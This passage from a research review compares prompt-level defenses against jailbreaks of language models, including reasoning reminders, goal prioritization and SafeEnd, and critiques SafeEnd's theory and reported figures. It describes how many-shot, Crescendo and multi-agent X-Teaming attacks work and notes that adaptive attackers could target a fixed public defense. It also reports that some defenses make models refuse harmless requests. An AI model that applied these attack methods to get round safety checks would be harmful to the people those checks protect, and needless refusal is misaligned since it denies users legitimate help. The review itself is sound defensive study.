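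Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the attack another chance to influence the model. This could explain why reasoning models are more vulnerable, but not why refusal examples in particular would increase that vulnerability. The examples show an assistant answering without reasoning, and this mismatch may have interfered with how the model normally decides, though nobody has tested that explanation.

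Evidence that reasoning itself makes models less safe is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on the attack. Yang (2025) found in *The Cost of Thinking* that turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the success rate of AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks, from 22.9% to 40.2%. In *Safety in Batches?* (2026), turning on reasoning in the same model lowered the success rates of two other attacks by 17 to 18 percentage points.

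It is also unclear how much reasoning contributes to the decision to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse from its activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The activations became strongly predictive as the model finished reading the prompt, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

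This appears to conflict with *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), which describes models that recognize a harmful request and then reason their way to answering it. But the text of the reasoning can be misleading. Ri and colleagues found that about 74% of apparent reversals came when the outcome was already nearly certain. If the decision forms that early, a reminder in the prompt at least comes early enough to affect it.

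### Reminders inside the reasoning

A company that runs a reasoning model can also insert a reminder into the model's reasoning, and the model then continues as if it had written the reminder. Yang compared this with a one-line request for a safe answer in the prompt. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench with reasoning turned on. R1 Llama 8B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

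| Model and attack | No defense | Reminder in the prompt | Safety text in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, harmful examples | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AutoDAN | 40.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| R1 Llama 8B, harmful examples | 43.5% | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| R1 Llama 8B, AutoDAN | 58.6% | 43.0% | 12.5% |

The reminder in the prompt helped in every case, but text in the reasoning worked at least as well and usually much better. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that also read images, where safety prompts in the input helped only marginally.

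*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested a plain statement of identity by beginning the model's reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Although the sentence doesn't mention harm or refusal, it raised refusals of harmful requests by more than 40 points in three models. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, it added about 30 points to the refusal rate achieved with a self-reminder in the prompt, and the model still answered about 97% of harmless requests. The harmful requests didn't include jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show that the sentence would overcome a persona attack. It is still better evidence for the effect of identity than Wang and colleagues' prompt, which also orders the model to refuse.

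The researchers suggest that the sentence works because the model, while reasoning, attends mostly to its own reasoning and little to the prompt. The sentence helped less when they placed it in the middle or near the end.

An early reminder can also cause over-refusal. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inserted a sentence about being a responsible AI, followed by a question about whether to answer at all. Placed at the very start of R1 Llama 8B's reasoning, this text nearly eliminated harmful output but led the model to reject many harmless requests. Moving it to just after the model had restated the request, when it had worked out what the user wanted, kept most of the safety and caused far fewer needless refusals.

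Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, insert a reminder into the model's reasoning whenever its uncertainty about the next token falls below a threshold. They chose this timing because they noticed that models tend to question a request's safety on their own when this uncertainty is low. On HarmBench, the safe rate rose from 45.0% to 90.5% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 57.5% to 95.0% for an 8-billion-parameter version. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities and control over its reasoning as it writes, so an operator who can edit only the prompt can't use it.

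## May 2026: one refusal placed last

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced SafeEnd, which puts a single refusal example after the user's message, whereas Wang and colleagues had put all of theirs before it. The example is always the same short exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass a system's security checks and an assistant apologizes, declines and recommends following the security guidelines. Under a many-shot attack, Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.5% of harmful requests without a defense, 58.0% with the exchange at the start of the prompt, and 4.2% with SafeEnd.

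### One refusal against many examples

The table shows attack success rates for many-shot attacks that end with a request from HarmBench. The defense that uses refusal examples is In-Context Defense with ten refusals.

| Model | No defense | Refusal examples | Goal prioritization | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 31.5% | 3.5% |
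| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced goal prioritization in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*. They argued that jailbreaks succeed because models learn to be both helpful and safe without learning which comes first. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Before each reply, the model writes a short analysis of whether answering would break the rule. The operator can hide this analysis from the user.

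On 1,000 jailbreak prompts, this lowered ChatGPT's attack success rate from 66.4% to 3.6%, compared with 28.1% for the self-reminder. The rate was 10.8% without the two examples and 10.5% without the analysis, so both contributed. Weaker models gained less. Vicuna 7B's rate, for instance, fell only from 57.8% to 35.0%.

The much poorer results for goal prioritization in the table may not be a fair test of the method. Chen and colleagues cite a different paper as its source and describe it as generating five candidate replies and ranking them, which isn't what Zhang and colleagues proposed.

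Chen and colleagues also tested SafeEnd on attacks that unfold over several messages. One, Crescendo, moves a conversation toward a harmful topic in small steps. Another, *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses several AI agents to plan a conversation and revise their messages when the model resists. GPT-4o was fairly resistant to many-shot attacks, but on HarmBench requests Crescendo succeeded 46.0% of the time and X-Teaming 89.3%. With SafeEnd, both attacks had a 0.0% success rate against all four models, on both HarmBench and AdvBench requests.

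SafeEnd seems to have only small side effects. Llama's refusals of harmless questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest, a similar set. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 3.2% on OKTest. A training method called MUSE lowered Llama's many-shot rate only to 25.0% and raised its XSTest refusals to 28.0%. Across seven tests of general ability and long-document reading, SafeEnd never lowered a score by as much as one point.

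The protection also held as attacks grew from 32 to 256 shots. Without a defense, Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over that range, and Llama's peaked at 64 shots. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. With SafeEnd, no model exceeded 4.2% at any length. This is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian account, in which a single refusal should have less effect as the number of harmful examples grows.

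### The same refusal in three places

Chen and colleagues tested placement by putting the exchange at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the harmful examples, or after the final request. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack and source of requests | No refusal | Refusal at the start | Refusal in the middle | Refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 63.5% | 58.0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
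| Many-shot, AdvBench | 74.8% | 69.0% | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 77.0% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 86.2% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that position matters, because the words are identical in all three places. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, 20 refusals before an attack only lowered its success rate from 61% to 54%, while a warning placed partly after it lowered the rate to 2%. SafeEnd shows that a refusal can work about as well as that warning when it comes last, so the 2024 refusals probably did poorly in large part because they came before the attack.

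The number of refusals seems to matter much less than their position. With ten refusals, Llama's rate was 55.0%, only three points below its rate with one refusal at the start. Moving that one refusal to the end lowered the rate by almost 54 points.

The 2024 puzzle is only half solved, because nobody has tested Anthropic's warning with all of its text placed before a many-shot attack. An instruction at the start might remain more effective than an example there, as the identity message did in the coding sessions.

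Besides being closer to the reply, a refusal at the end comes after the attacker's request, while one at the start or in the middle comes before it. In the first row, moving the refusal from the start to the middle roughly halves the odds of a harmful answer, while moving it from the middle to the end divides them by about 17. If only closeness to the reply mattered, the effect might have grown more evenly.

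Testing the refusal in a fourth position, after the last harmful example and just before the request, would help separate the two explanations. If that also lowered the rate to about 4%, closeness would be enough. If the rate stayed near 40%, the benefit would depend on putting something between the request and the reply.

### Which request the model answers

A chat prompt normally ends with the message the model is supposed to answer. With SafeEnd, it ends with a different request that an assistant has already refused. The model might therefore not answer the attacker simply because it no longer treats the attacker's request as the current one.

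Whether this happens depends on the layout of the prompt. If the added exchange is part of the user's message, the model receives a question followed by a sample dialogue and must infer that the question still needs an answer. If the exchange is formatted as separate chat turns, the prompt ends with the assistant's refusal, which can look like a response to both requests. The model might then repeat the apology or add nothing of substance. The appendix gives the wording of the exchange but not the chat format, so it's unclear from the paper which request the model answers.

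Chen and colleagues judged replies with LlamaGuard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its labels would not have shown the difference, because a harmless reply to the wrong question is still safe.

Several results would make sense if the model had lost track of the attacker's request, since the outcome seems to have hardly depended on the attack once the exchange was in place. SafeEnd left no successes in 16 tests of multi-message attacks, including one with an undefended success rate of 100%, whereas a defense that merely weakens an attack usually leaves a few. In the many-shot tests on HarmBench, the success rates for all four models fell to between 3.5% and 4.5%, from starting rates of 10.2% to 63.5%. The length of the attack also made almost no difference.

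The scores on harmless tasks are evidence against this. Llama got 77.8% of a set of school mathematics problems right with SafeEnd and 78.1% without it, which it could not have done by answering the question about security checks. If the layout was the same in every test, the model can still find and answer the user's question, at least when that question makes sense by itself. The last message of a gradual attack often relies on earlier messages, so an unrelated exchange could disrupt it more than it disrupts a mathematics problem.

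Researchers could test whether the model still follows the user's request under attack by ending a many-shot attack with a harmless question, adding the refusal after it, and seeing whether the model answers. They could also replace the refusal with an exchange about something like unit conversions. If that stopped the attacks too, the content of the refusal would have little to do with SafeEnd's success.

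### Drifting activations

Chen and colleagues based SafeEnd on a theory of how many-shot attacks work. To develop the theory, they first put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token. To plot these thousands of numbers on a flat chart, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They computed these directions from harmful and harmless prompts without examples, so the chart mostly separates those two kinds of prompt.

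With one example before the request, the model's activations for the request were among those for harmful prompts. They moved toward the activations for harmless prompts as the number of examples rose to 2, 4 and 8, and were entirely on the harmless side with 16. The researchers call this activation drift. They conclude that the attack gradually stops the model from recognizing the request as harmful, with each example adding a small shift in the same direction.

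In this explanation, the examples change how the model represents the request, regardless of which character it speaks as, whereas in the role-play view they change the character itself. Both could happen at once, and the chart does not measure the model's character.

A request's position on the chart doesn't determine whether the model answers it. Qwen's activations had fully crossed to the harmless side by 16 examples, but Qwen gave harmful answers to at most 39.5% of requests, even in much longer attacks. The chart also has no control with harmless examples. Sixteen exchanges about cooking might move the request too, because the directions come from short prompts, and Lampinen and colleagues found that what a direction represents can change over a long conversation.

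### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error on an example, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can undo a model's safety training. On this theory, harmful examples in a prompt have much the same effect for one reply, without changing the stored parameters.

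The idea builds on *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025). In most current language models, an attention layer collects information from earlier tokens and passes it to a smaller network, which multiplies it by a table of weights. Dherin and colleagues prove that one can delete part of the prompt and get exactly the same output by changing those weights.

A case with single numbers shows how. Say the attention layer outputs 2 without an example in the prompt and 3 with it, and the weight is 10. With the example, the next step gives 10 × 3 = 30. Without it, a weight of 15 gives the same result, since 15 × 2 = 30. The example therefore has the same effect as adding 5 to the weight. In general, the change in the weights is

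ΔW = (W δA) Aᵀ / ‖A‖²,

where W is the table of weights, A is the attention layer's output without the example, and δA is the difference that the example makes to that output. Here that is (10 × 1) × 2 / 4 = 5.

This works for any text, harmful or not, so it doesn't show that harmful examples act like training on harmful answers. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but note that any series of additive changes can take that form. Their evidence for a closer resemblance comes from models trained on linear regression, a simple form of curve fitting. In those models, reading examples and fine-tuning on them reduced errors in similar ways.

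Chen and colleagues apply the idea to many-shot attacks with this formula:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L(qᵢ, aᵢ)

ΔZ(x) is the shift in the activations for the attacker's request, x. The sum runs over N harmful examples, each with a question qᵢ and an answer aᵢ. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. ∇L measures how the loss changes when each parameter increases slightly, and the minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, making the harmful answer more probable. ∇Z(x) converts the change in parameters into a change in activations, and η sets the size of the step. The formula is first-order, meaning it treats the effect as linear, which is accurate only for small steps.

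The derivation assumes much of what it is supposed to prove, namely that the harmful examples change the model's activations as a step of gradient descent on them would. It defines the shifted activations as those the model would have after such a step, then works out what the step would do.

As written, the formula also fails to predict the drift. It divides the sum by N, so if every example pushes equally hard in the same direction, the average push from 16 examples is the same as from one. For the shift to grow with the number of examples, η would have to grow, and the paper gives no reason why it should.

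The formula also doesn't allow for position, because a sum is the same in any order. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) had already raised this as a general objection. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but when the researchers reordered eight examples in a prompt for LLaMA 7B, the predictions changed. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis." Chen and colleagues cite this paper in support of the fine-tuning view, but their own placement test is an example of the problem it describes.

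### A correction after the request

To explain the defense, Chen and colleagues add a second term:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Models such as Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed last therefore can't change the activations for the attacker's request, and ΔZ_safe(x) must be zero at those tokens. The refusal works best in this position, so its effect there can't come from reversing the shift that the harmful examples cause in the request's activations.

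The formula from Dherin and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Text that comes after the request doesn't change the attention layer's output at the request, so δA and the change in the weights are both zero.

The refusal can still affect the reply, because the reply's tokens can draw on both the request and the refusal. The theory might be repaired using *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025), which extends the earlier result so that every position in the text has its own change in weights, including the last position before the reply. However, the repaired theory would describe different activations from those in the formula. Chen and colleagues do not report activations with the refusal in place, so it is unknown whether any move back toward the harmful side of the chart.

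They argue that one refusal can outweigh dozens of harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to respond to a huge variety of harmful requests in nearly the same way. In their account, a refusal pushes the model strongly in one direction, while the harmful examples push it more weakly in scattered directions. They did not measure the size of either push.

The SafeEnd paper supports this with *Safety at One Shot* (2026), with which it shares several authors. That paper found that models made unsafe by fine-tuning on harmful data became safe again after fine-tuning on a single safe example. But the example changed the models' parameters, which text in a prompt can't do. The placement test also fits the argument poorly, because a refusal that was powerful in itself should have lowered the rate below 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt.

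### Figures that don't match their labels

Some of the published numbers need checking. The main results, labeled "32-shot," include 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. But in the paper's discussion of longer attacks, Llama reached 63.5% at 64 shots, and Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The main table may show each model's highest rate instead of its rate at 32 shots.

This matters most for the smaller effects. The placement results are also labeled 32-shot. If all three positions were tested with attacks of that length, the gap between 58.0% and 4.2% is still valid. But the undefended rate for Llama at 32 shots could be lower than 63.5%, in which case a refusal at the start may have given no protection.

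The figures for prompt length have a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues list the average number of tokens in a prompt for eight models "after applying SafeEnd," such as 2,649 for GPT-4o. All eight numbers are identical to those Rahman and colleagues published a year earlier for their own attacks, which did not involve SafeEnd. The table therefore doesn't measure how many tokens SafeEnd adds, although the number is surely small because the added exchange is only 16 words long.

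Errors like these make independent confirmation more important, but none seems to have appeared between May and early December 2026. It would not take much equipment, since Ackerman and Panickssery ran their many-shot experiments with the same Llama model on a single rented graphics processor.

### Attackers who know the defense

Fixed defensive prompts usually fail against attacks designed around them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adapted attacks beat each of three such defenses more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test SafeEnd this way and leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. The X-Teaming attack responds to the model's replies, but it was not designed to deal with a refusal placed after its own messages.

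Zhang and colleagues did run a small test of this kind on goal prioritization. They wrote four prompts intended to reverse its order of priorities, and ChatGPT's attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 7.8%. A program that can try thousands of prompts would be a harder test. An attacker could use one against SafeEnd, because its exchange is always the same and its wording is public. An operator could vary the example between conversations, but Chen and colleagues tested only one, so it is unclear how much of the protection depends on its exact words.
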